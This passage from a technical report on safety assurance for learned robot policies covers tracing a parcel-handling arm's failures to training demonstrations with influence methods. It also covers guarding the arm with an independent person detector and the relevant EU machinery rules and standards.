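| Origin and traceability | **New form:** simulator version, seeds, parameter ranges and checkpoints | **Translates**, with the policy version added to each attempt |
| Annotation | **No counterpart:** a program calculates the reward | **New form:** checks on the success labels and the reward |
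| Protection against corruption | **Translates** to the code, settings and checkpoints | **Translates** |
| Completeness | **New form:** ranges, combinations and changes during an episode | **New form:** counts of conditions for each policy version |
| Representativeness | **New form:** the test conditions follow the ODD, but the training conditions are wider | **New form:** the final test follows the ODD, but the practice data changes with the policy |
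| Independence | **New form:** new seeds, reserved terrain and real trials | **Translates:** test parcels never appear in practice |

The eight subjects in DA-04 include no counterpart for the reward, the stopping rule or the limits on exploration. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without harm, but a real arm needs limits on its speed, force and reach while it practises. These limits also affect what data the arm collects. If the firm keeps the arm at half speed every night, the policy will have no data of its own from full speed, however many parcels the arm has handled.

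## Can a robot's failure be traced to particular demonstrations?

When a robot drops a parcel beside a worker, an investigator needs to know why, and the developer has to show that its correction removed the cause. Developers of conventional airborne software describe each fault in a problem report, find the code responsible, change it and repeat the tests. A neural network has no faulty line of code, and the nearest equivalent is a group of demonstrations from which the policy learned the wrong movement.

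When a robot drops a parcel, training records can show that a particular demonstration was used to train that checkpoint of the policy, but the policy might have dropped the parcel without it. Data attribution estimates how the policy's behaviour would have differed without the demonstration. It still depends on good records, since nobody can estimate the effect of files that the developer has lost.

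### Estimating the effect of one example

The reference test is to remove the suspect data, retrain and compare the new policy with the original. Testing each of the parcel firm's 1,600 training demonstrations this way would take at least 1,600 training runs, and in practice several times that many, because two runs on identical data usually produce slightly different policies.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It is an older statistical tool that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If L is the loss and n is the number of training examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test case by about

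(1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L(test) and ∇L(z) describe how the loss on each example would change with a small change in each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse accounts for the other training examples, which constrain some weights more than others.

Suppose a policy has one weight, the gripping force, and training sets it to the average of 100 demonstrations, 20 newtons. One demonstrator used only 10 newtons, and a test bag needs 25. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 20 − 10 = 10 for that demonstration and 20 − 25 = −5 for the test bag, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the demonstration changes the test loss by (1/100) × (−5) × 10 = −0.5. Recalculating the average without it gives almost exactly the same change. Removing the demonstration lowers the loss,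 so the demonstration was harmful for this bag.

Papers use different signs and scales for influence scores, so an investigator should record which convention applies. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. The scores are also standardised across the training set, so they rank the examples but don't give the size of the effect.

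For a network with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries. The method in *TRAK* (2023) makes the calculation manageable. It treats the network as roughly linear near its trained weights, then multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix to compress it into a much shorter list φ. With the compressed training gradients stacked in a table G, the core of the score is

φ_testᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ φ_train

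In some of the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, each list had 4,000 numbers, so GᵀG had only 16 million entries. Those experiments used 100 checkpoints to compute the scores.

A datamodel predicts a model's performance from the list of examples in its training set. To build one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record how well each performs. They then fit a number τ to every example, so that adding up the numbers for a subset S predicts the performance of a model trained on it:

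predicted performance = Σ τᵢ, over the examples i in S

In *Datamodels* (2022), such predictions almost perfectly matched the real outputs on new subsets of CIFAR-10. The researchers trained 100 models on each subset and averaged their outputs to get a reliable figure for comparison, which suggests how unreliable a single training run can be.

### When a failure takes many actions

These methods need a test case with a correct answer, but nobody records the correct command for every moment a robot operates. A failure may also have no single wrong action behind it. For example, a bag may slip during the lift because the gripper approached it from a poor angle two seconds earlier.

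Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore define a demonstration's influence by its effect on the return of a whole episode, which is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The return depends on friction, weight and everything else in the room, and nobody has a formula for those. But the probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of term:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × …

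Here s is the situation at each step and a is the robot's action. Training data changes the π terms, which belong to the policy, and leaves the physical terms alone. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the physical terms disappear when we calculate how the sum changes with the weights. For m recorded episodes of T steps, the influence of demonstration ξ is approximately

(1/m) Σ R(τ) × (1/T) Σ Σ A

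R(τ) is the return of episode τ. The two inner sums run over every moment in the episode and every moment in the demonstration. A is an ordinary influence score, which estimates how giving the demonstrated moment more weight would change the log-probability of the action the robot took.

With only one failed episode, this formula assigns blame to every demonstration that encouraged anything the arm did before the drop, including a good approach. Adding successful episodes helps because the credit for the same approach cancels much of that blame. Agia and colleagues found that the rankings settled after 25 to 50 episodes on two simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. An arm that drops one parcel in 10,000 would probably complete 100 ordinary picks without a failure, so an investigator would have to recreate the conditions of the accident.

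The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 300 demonstrations each, and on three tasks with a physical arm, with 120 to 160 each. One physical task is a good test of attribution because the researchers deliberately built the cause of failure into the demonstrations. The robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. The policy learned to associate the two, and against a white background it often pulled horizontally and knocked down the upper book. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. The method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, and a policy retrained on the filtered data succeeded in 84%.

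In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. The researchers then changed the distribution of weight inside the bin, which a camera can't see, and the policy failed every time because it always slid the bin. When the researchers filtered or added demonstrations by influence, the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. The sliding demonstrations were sound when people recorded them, so it is more useful to report that the ODD left out the bin's weight distribution than to blame the demonstrations.

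A simpler method can also improve a policy, though it explains the policy's failures less well. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, which trains a small classifier to distinguish the robot's positions in successful episodes from those in failed ones. It then discards demonstrations with a low average predicted chance of success. On four physical tasks with 40 to 120 demonstrations each, this raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points. On a simulated peg task, the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, compared with 88.2% when the researchers instead added the robot's own successful episodes to the training data.

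Demo-SCORE discarded demonstrations in which the robot approached a strawberry from above or held a pen by the edge of its cap. People might not have recognized these strategies as unreliable, because every demonstration had succeeded. But a classifier like Demo-SCORE's learns what usually accompanies failure, which may not be the cause. Agia and colleagues report that it attributed failures on the book task to the stacked book instead of the background, and that it couldn't work on the bin task at all because the policy had no successes to compare. They developed the rival method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

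### Larger pools and larger policies

Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) used datamodels in *DataMIL* to find demonstrations in a large pool that would help with a new task. In simulation, they trained 10,000 small policies on random subsets, which took 60 to 70 GPU-hours. For a larger policy, they worked backwards through the last 100 training steps to calculate a metagradient, which is the change in the final result when one training example gets slightly more weight. They avoided robot trials by scoring policies on how closely their actions matched those in a few held-back demonstrations. This score generally predicts real success poorly, but in their simulated tests, selecting data with it worked nearly as well as using true success rates.

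The data-selection method averaged about 10% better than the best alternative across 50 simulated tasks. On LIBERO the advantage was small, 37.8% against 36.4%. In four tests using Open X-Embodiment data and two physical robots, the method selected at most 1% of the pooled data for each test. The average success rate was 61.0%, compared with 40.0% for the best similarity-based method and 30.9% for random selection. Each test had only 14 to 39 trials and one training run, so the individual results are rough.

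The demonstrations they ranked as most helpful and most harmful often looked alike and came from the same dataset, so an investigator watching the videos might not be able to tell them apart.

In this work, the starting policy had already trained on the same pooled datasets, so the scores measure the effect of training on them again. They don't show what a pool contributed the first time, which is what someone investigating an existing policy would want to know.

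By 2026, influence estimates for fine-tuning data required little enough computation to be practical for VLA policies. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the CUPID approach to π0. The gradient of a network layer is the product of two lists of numbers, the layer's input and its error signal, so *ATHENA* compresses both lists before multiplying them. It then keeps only the strongest patterns in the compressed gradients. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks, this cut the calculation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26. At the same rate, the parcel firm would need about 22 GPU-hours for its roughly 480,000 recorded moments, assuming 300 per episode, plus the robot trials.

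Removing the worst-ranked tenth of the simulated demonstrations raised π0's success rate slightly, from 43.4% to 44.7% in clean scenes and from 15.4% to 17.7% in varied ones. The same removal helped π0.5 more, raising its success rate from 57.0% to 67.3% in clean scenes, which suggests that the faults were in the data and not specific to one policy. On six physical tasks, removing the worst-ranked third of 720 demonstrations raised success from 60% to 68%, a difference that chance could explain with 150 trials per condition. Removing a random third instead resulted in 50% success, and chance is less likely to explain the gap between that and 68%.

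### How far to trust a score

These experiments remove many demonstrations at once, so they test a ranking but don't show that any individual score is correct. There are good reasons to doubt individual scores in large networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow networks, frequent errors for deep and wide ones, and very imprecise estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy also depended on the test case. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) reports that the scores become more sensitive to small changes in the test input as the input gets larger. Camera images are large inputs, so an investigator should repeat the calculation on neighbouring frames and check whether the same demonstrations rank highest.

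The dispute is partly about how to validate influence estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and researchers' validation procedures. Removing one example from a large dataset may change a network less than a new random seed does, so an estimate can disagree with a single retraining run without being wrong.

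An investigator can use approximate influence scores to shortlist the demonstrations that may have contributed to a failure. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), treating the network as linear adds substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can hide the influential examples. However, the formal results assume more training examples than weights. A VLA policy fine-tuned on 480,000 moments doesn't meet this assumption because it has thousands of times more weights than examples.

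Often there may be no single highly influential demonstration. Dass and colleagues note that training uses each example only a few times, so its effect is small and hard to measure. They get steadier results by scoring whole demonstrations or parts of them instead of single moments. Grouping demonstrations also helps when some teach the same thing. If two operators both taught the arm the same bad grip, removing either operator's demonstrations might change nothing, and testing one operator at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributed to the failure. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method ignores such interactions. An investigator could score demonstrations by grip, operator and day, then test the suspicious groups together.

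Failures are harder to trace to the pooled data or the backbone. A ranking of the firm's 1,600 demonstrations always puts one at the top, even if the fault came from the pool. At the rate Xu and colleagues achieved, scoring a million pooled demonstrations would take roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a large company. But the firm would need the files, and Xu and colleagues warn that estimates made for fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining. The firm also can't score the backbone's web images, because it doesn't have them.

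### Investigating a dropped parcel

Suppose the parcel arm drops a half-empty soft bag beside the belt. According to the log, the gripper closed on one corner and the bag slid out during the lift. The investigator runs the logged images through the archived checkpoint with the same random seed and gets the same commands as in the log. The gripper pads aren't worn and the camera hasn't moved. The investigator can now claim that the policy commanded a corner grip and the arm carried it out.

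Next, staff prepare similar bags and keep people out of the arm's reach while it attempts 200 picks. It drops 24 of the bags. The investigator can now claim that the fault recurs in about 12% of picks with these bags. Earlier tests could easily have missed it. If only one parcel in 20,000 is such a bag, the 30,000 picks that supported the drop limit had about an 84% chance of including no such drop.

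The investigator then uses the 200 picks to calculate each demonstration's influence. The training set includes 160 demonstrations with soft bags, and in 48 of them the operator lifted the bag by a corner. Of the 60 demonstrations with the most harmful scores, 41 are corner lifts, whereas a random 60 would include about two. The corner lifts are therefore strongly suspected of causing the failure, but the influence scores are only approximate. Once somebody suspected the grip, they could have found the same 48 demonstrations by searching the videos, and that search would be a sensible check on the ranking.

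For the retraining test, the firm trains five policies with different random seeds on each of three versions of the data. One version leaves out the suspects. Another leaves out 48 other soft-bag demonstrations, to check that the result doesn't come merely from having less data. Each policy attempts 200 picks with fresh bags, and the scoring is blind. The results might look like this:

| Training data | Drops in 1,000 picks |
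|---|---|
| All 1,600 demonstrations | 120 |
| Without 48 other soft-bag demonstrations | 125 |
| Without the 48 corner lifts | 30 |

If the corner lifts had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five policies trained without them would drop fewer bags than any of the five trained on every demonstration. An investigator who gets this result can claim that including the corner lifts raised the drop rate for these bags, with this training method and this starting policy.

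That is still a claim about a rate. The drop rate fell from 12% to 3%, so about three quarters of such drops would probably not have happened without the corner lifts, as long as those demonstrations didn't also prevent other drops. Nobody can tell whether the bag that fell beside the belt was one of them. The test also can't trace a drop to one of the 48 demonstrations or to the operator who recorded it.

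After deleting the files, the firm must show that the retrained policy can complete its own 30,000 picks without a drop before closing the problem report. It must also repeat its coverage count, because the 48 deleted demonstrations may have been the only ones to show soft bags in evening light. Chen and colleagues warn that filtering can narrow the range of situations a policy has trained on. The firm could record replacements in which the gripper holds the middle of the bag, add them to the training data, and repeat the test.

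If the drop rate had instead stayed near 12% without the corner lifts, the firm would have suspected the downloaded policy. It could fine-tune a different one on the same 1,600 demonstrations and see whether that policy also grips bags by the corner. If it didn't, the firm would have good reason to replace the original policy, but it still couldn't identify the data responsible.

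## Is a narrow learned safety function easier to assure than a whole policy?

Each time the parcel firm retrains its policy, it has to complete another 30,000 picks without a drop, and even then it can't rule out rare behaviour learned from the pooled data or the backbone. It could avoid much of this work by giving the policy no safety credit, meaning that nothing in the safety case depends on the policy choosing well. The firm would assume that the policy might command any movement at any moment, and would assure a small, separate function that limits the harm, such as one that stops the arm when it detects a person nearby.

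### The monitor-and-stop architecture

The policy generates movement commands as before. A monitor with its own sensors checks whether anyone is inside a zone around the arm. Switching logic, a short conventional program on a safety controller, passes the policy's commands to the motors only while the monitor signals that the zone is empty. If the signal changes or arrives late, the logic cuts off the policy and triggers a conventional stop, which brakes the joints. The policy cannot override the stop.

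The monitor doesn't have to be a neural network. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes AI inside a safety function from non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. If the firm used a laser scanner to stop the arm whenever anything crosses a line, that safety function would be conventional and would need no training data.

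The drawback is that a simple scanner can't tell a worker from a trolley. If something crosses the line 60 times an hour and each stop lasts 20 seconds, the arm loses a third of its working time. If only ten of those crossings are people, a detector that recognised people would cut the loss to less than 6%. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for using AI, that conventional safety measures often restrict autonomous machines too much.

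### When a stop protects people

The monitor has to detect the hazard early enough for the arm to stop before contact. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The detector takes 0.2 seconds, the controller 0.05 seconds and the brakes 0.35 seconds. In that time the person covers 0.96 metres and the arm about 0.43 metres, so the monitored zone has to extend about 1.4 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for errors in locating the person. Every further tenth of a second spent on detection adds 0.26 metres.

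Stopping also has to be safe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires a machine to cut the energy to its actuators after a normal stop without letting a piece it is holding fall. A suction gripper that needs power to hold a parcel would not comply, so the firm would need a gripper that holds without power or a monitored stop that keeps the power on. A stop can also trap a hand between the gripper and the belt. Cutting the power to a two-legged robot may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

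The monitor must also be independent of the policy. It needs its own camera, computer and power supply so that a fault in the policy's equipment can't disable it, and its errors shouldn't coincide with the policy's. Suppose the policy drives the arm at a worker once in 1,000 encounters and the monitor's detector misses one worker in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in a million encounters. But suppose both happen only when low sun shines into the cameras, which occurs in 1% of encounters. Each failure must then occur in 10% of those encounters, so the two coincide in 1% × 10% × 10% of all encounters, or one in 10,000. Building the detector on the policy's pretrained image encoder could also make their failures coincide more often.

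The Regulation requires protective devices to stop the moving parts, or prevent them from starting, if a component is missing or fails. A safety controller can detect a broken cable or a crashed program, but it can't detect when a working network misclassifies a crouching worker as a box, so the firm also needs data evidence for the detector.

### Data evidence for a person detector

The detector has to determine whether any part of a person is inside the zone. The firm could describe its ODD with four bands of lighting, six kinds of clothing, five postures, three degrees of concealment, six positions in the zone and three kinds of carried object. That makes 6,480 combinations, compared with the 244 million for the policy's twelve parameters. At one minute each, staff could stage every combination in 108 hours with the arm switched off.

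Labels are easier to check because a person is either in the zone or not. Two annotators can work independently and settle their disagreements using another camera's recording. Floor pressure mats could provide a further check, although they wouldn't register a hand reaching over the belt. The firm must decide how to label borderline cases, such as a sleeve that crosses the line while the hand inside it doesn't.

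The most relevant measure is the miss rate per entry, or the share of entries for which the detector sends no stop signal within 0.2 seconds. The miss rate per frame can be misleading because misses in successive frames may share a cause. At ten frames a second, the detector gets two frames in 0.2 seconds. If it misses 3% of frames independently, it misses both in 0.09% of entries, but if both misses have a common cause, such as a dark coat, the figure could be 3%.

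If the detector catches all of 3,000 independent entries, the firm can claim with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is below 0.1%. The 6,480 staged entries might provide much less evidence. If 20 employees performed them, and entries by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the entries would be equivalent to about 195 independent ones and rule out only miss rates above 1.5%. With 200 people, the same number of entries would be equivalent to about 1,570 and rule out rates above 0.19%. The firm would therefore gain more evidence by recruiting more people than by filming the same ones again.

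To make the test set independent, the firm can reserve particular people, garments and recording sessions for it. The training data should still include every type of clothing, since the simulated SMIRK system missed many road workers after its developers left them out of training. For example, one model of reflective jacket could go into training and another into the test. The firm also needs several weeks of ordinary footage to learn how often each condition occurs, because the staged set greatly overrepresents rare postures.

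The firm can test each new detector on stored recordings, which is a major advantage over the policy. This works because the detector's output doesn't affect whether a person walks into the zone, whereas every movement the policy makes changes its next image. The firm still has to limit how often it reuses the test. It also needs some new recordings when it changes the policy, because a different policy may move the arm in ways that hide people from the camera.

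| Evidence | VLA policy | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Most demonstrations show other robots and places | The firm can take every image with the depot's own cameras |
| Origin | Much of the backbone's data is private | The firm can document all of it if it avoids an undocumented pretrained network |
| Annotation | Several different commands may be correct | The person is in the zone or not |
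| Completeness | 244 million combinations, plus the wording of instructions | 6,480 combinations, plus conditions nobody listed |
| Representativeness | Only the local demonstrations come from the depot | The firm can compare its data with footage from the depot |
| Test-set independence | The firm can't check the pool or backbone for overlap | The firm can reserve people, clothes and sessions |
| Testing a new version | 30,000 physical picks to support the drop limit | Stored entries, with limits on reuse |

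The entry on origin may be hard to achieve. Developers usually start a detector from a network already trained on general photographs. If the firm did the same, it would face a smaller version of its problem with the backbone. But a detector doesn't need to understand instructions or plan movements, so training one entirely on documented images is more realistic than training a VLA policy that way.

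### How low the miss rate has to be

If people enter the zone ten times an hour and the detector misses 0.1% of them, it misses someone about once every 100 hours. Most of those people would probably be unharmed, because the policy usually moves the arm from belt to bin without hitting anyone. But the firm can't count on that without giving the policy some safety credit after all.

Engineers grade conventional safety functions by their rate of dangerous failures. Performance Level d, which robot cells have commonly needed for protective stops, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the detector's misses alone had to stay below that rate, it could miss at most one entry in ten million. To prove that the detector met this limit, the firm would need about 30 million independent entries without a miss.

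This comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector, because the hourly rates for conventional devices mainly count random hardware faults. Engineers control design errors separately, through the development process and tests with standard objects. A neural network's misses are closer to design errors, but no standard object can represent every coat and posture. Many misses are also brief, and a person detected half a second late may still be out of the arm's reach. A second sensor of a different type would reduce the risk further if its misses don't coincide with the camera's.

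The firm can test a detector to a given failure rate far more cheaply than it can test the policy, but the detector's failure rate must be much lower than the one in 10,000 the firm set for drops. Testing alone won't establish such a low rate, so the firm would also need mechanical limits on the arm's force, a different kind of sensor, or both.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A firm that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so the Regulation would apply to the parcel firm even if it never sold a robot arm.

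Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A learned detector that the firm bought as a separate product could fall under this entry. One that the firm trained and built into its own machine could fall under the next entry, which covers embedded systems of the same kind. According to the European Parliament's summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for products in Part A. Ordinary devices for detecting people are listed in Part B, which has separate procedures.

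The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in service, so a detector with frozen weights would fall outside Part A. The testing company Intertek favours a broader reading that can include models whose weights no longer change, because they learned their behaviour from data, but its interpretation is not law. The European Commission's guidance might help, but according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's draft on AI-supported safety functions had not received full approval by October 2026, and even the final version won't be binding. The firm should plan for a third-party assessment, since discovering later that it needed one would be expensive.

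The Regulation adds control-system requirements for autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep each record for a year and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. Conventional joint limits can enforce the movement space, but no equally simple program can keep a VLA policy to its defined task.

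In July 2026 the European Union amended these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists data governance and technical documentation among the subjects to carry over from the AI Act. Until those requirements apply, a system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards will also be presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised AI standards exist yet under the Machinery Regulation, although its essential requirements will still apply. A detector could therefore go into service in 2027 before the machinery rules contain detailed requirements for its training data.

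The Omnibus also limits the legal benefit to the firm of giving its policy no safety credit. Under the AI Act, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its developer calls it. The firm could argue that a policy failure endangers nobody because the separate stop works, but an assessor would be right to ask about hazards the stop doesn't cover, such as a falling parcel.

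### Standards for learned sensors

TR 5469 describes risk factors and methods, but as a technical report it doesn't set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC's TS 22440 series (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to set them. Part 1 contains the requirements, and work on it began in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 gives guidance on AI inside safety functions and on conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026. In October 2026 the German certifier TÜV SÜD described the series as still in development.

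Separate documents cover sensors that protect people, whether or not the sensors use machine learning. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), numbered TS 62998-1, sets requirements for developing such sensors and integrating them into machines. It applies to types of sensor whose own standard is missing or incomplete, which would include many camera-based detectors. A draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), would turn this technical specification into a full standard.

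IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), numbered TS 62998-3, is the part closest to EASA's concern with representative data. It gives guidance on the physical properties that make test objects representative of what the sensor must detect, and on interference from surrounding objects. For a laser scanner, one important property is how much light clothing reflects. It is harder to say which properties matter for a neural network, because its response may depend on a combination of outline, texture and background that nobody has identified.

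### What certifiers have approved

TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes the first TS 62998 certificate for an outdoor safety laser scanner, a SICK device that stops a machine when it detects a person, even in fog, rain or snow. Certificates for learned perception are much rarer. The clearest case is a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people in a critical zone and stop the machine. The sensor's maker announced in Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that it had been certified under EN 61508 to Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four levels. The company claims the sensor is the first of its kind in the world.

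Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports that an ultrasonic sensor has reached a higher level, SIL 2 and Performance Level d. Sonair says the sensor has fewer than 1.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours. The certifier exida issued a type-examination certificate for it under the old Machinery Directive. Poor light wouldn't affect such a sensor, so the parcel firm could use one alongside a camera.

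Three other recent announcements concern AI safety, but none reports approval of a learned detector. In August, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive document on AI safety. The certificate covers the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng's development processes, not any particular perception system. NVIDIA reported in June that Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was building a human-detection system on NVIDIA's safety platform, but NVIDIA did not announce a certificate for the detector. In November, B&I's *Sick und Nvidia entwickeln Dynamic Safety* reported that SICK was still evaluating AI-based safety with NVIDIA.

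Certifiers are also working out what evidence to accept. TÜV SÜD says that few established procedures produce AI test results suitable for conformity assessment. It has partnered with QuantPi, whose platform tests a system and reports its performance with confidence limits, without access to the model's weights or training data. This would suit the parcel firm if it bought a detector from a supplier that kept its data secret. The method departs from EASA's approach, in which the training data is part of the evidence. It also puts more weight on the test set, because confidence limits calculated from images of well-lit, standing workers don't apply to someone crouching in the dark.

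### Limits and replies

Even a detector with such a narrow job needs training data for rare clothing and postures. BitCity's *OMRON presenta una nuova telecamera per il rilevamento umano* (2026) describes a camera module that OMRON developed for workers in clean-room suits, because the suits distort the outline of the body. OMRON also trained it on people sitting, crouching and lying down. The parcel firm could reduce the problem by requiring everyone near the arm to wear the same reflective jacket. But a visitor may not have one, and a worker may collapse with the jacket hidden under a parcel. In those cases, a sensor that responds to any object is more reliable than one trained to recognise people.

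Frequent stops are another problem, because the parcel arm works beside people and a zone that extends 1.4 metres beyond its reach might rarely be empty. The firm could slow the arm when someone approaches and stop it only when they come closer, since a slower arm needs less distance to stop. It could also move the workers' stations. Both measures would reduce output somewhat. Workers who trust the arm to stop may also enter the zone more often, which gives the detector more chances to miss them.

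A learned detector is easiest to justify when it can only add protection. ifm (2026) sells an AI camera for mobile machines as an "additional layer of protection" that warns the operator. If the parcel firm kept its laser scanner and let the detector trigger extra stops, a miss would leave workers no worse protected than before, but the firm wouldn't recover any of the time lost to trolleys. To recover that time, the detector would have to cancel some of the scanner's stops, and a miss could then leave a worker with no protection. The firm would need strong data evidence for this use, which is its reason for buying the detector.

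Some hazards arise when nobody is in the zone, so a person detector would not react to them. The arm could put a leaking battery in a bin of cardboard, or misread an instruction and send medicine to the wrong address. A robot carrying soup could spill it on an empty floor, and someone could slip on it a minute later. If a person did approach, stopping halfway through pouring might make the spill worse.

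Supporters of the architecture can reply that each known hazard can have its own narrow function. A barcode reader can check the parcel's destination, a scale can reject overweight loads, and a temperature sensor can stop the robot from lifting a hot container. The firm can also extend the person detector's zone to everywhere a parcel might fall, and put a tray under the arm's path. The policy's drop rate would then matter much less to safety, and the firm might no longer need 30,000 picks after every update.

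This reply is convincing for the depot, where the arm has a dozen approved instructions and engineers can list most of the ways it could hurt someone. It is much weaker for a household robot that accepts any request. A pan of oil, a bottle of bleach and a child's medicine each need a different check, and the next instruction may involve something nobody has built a check for.
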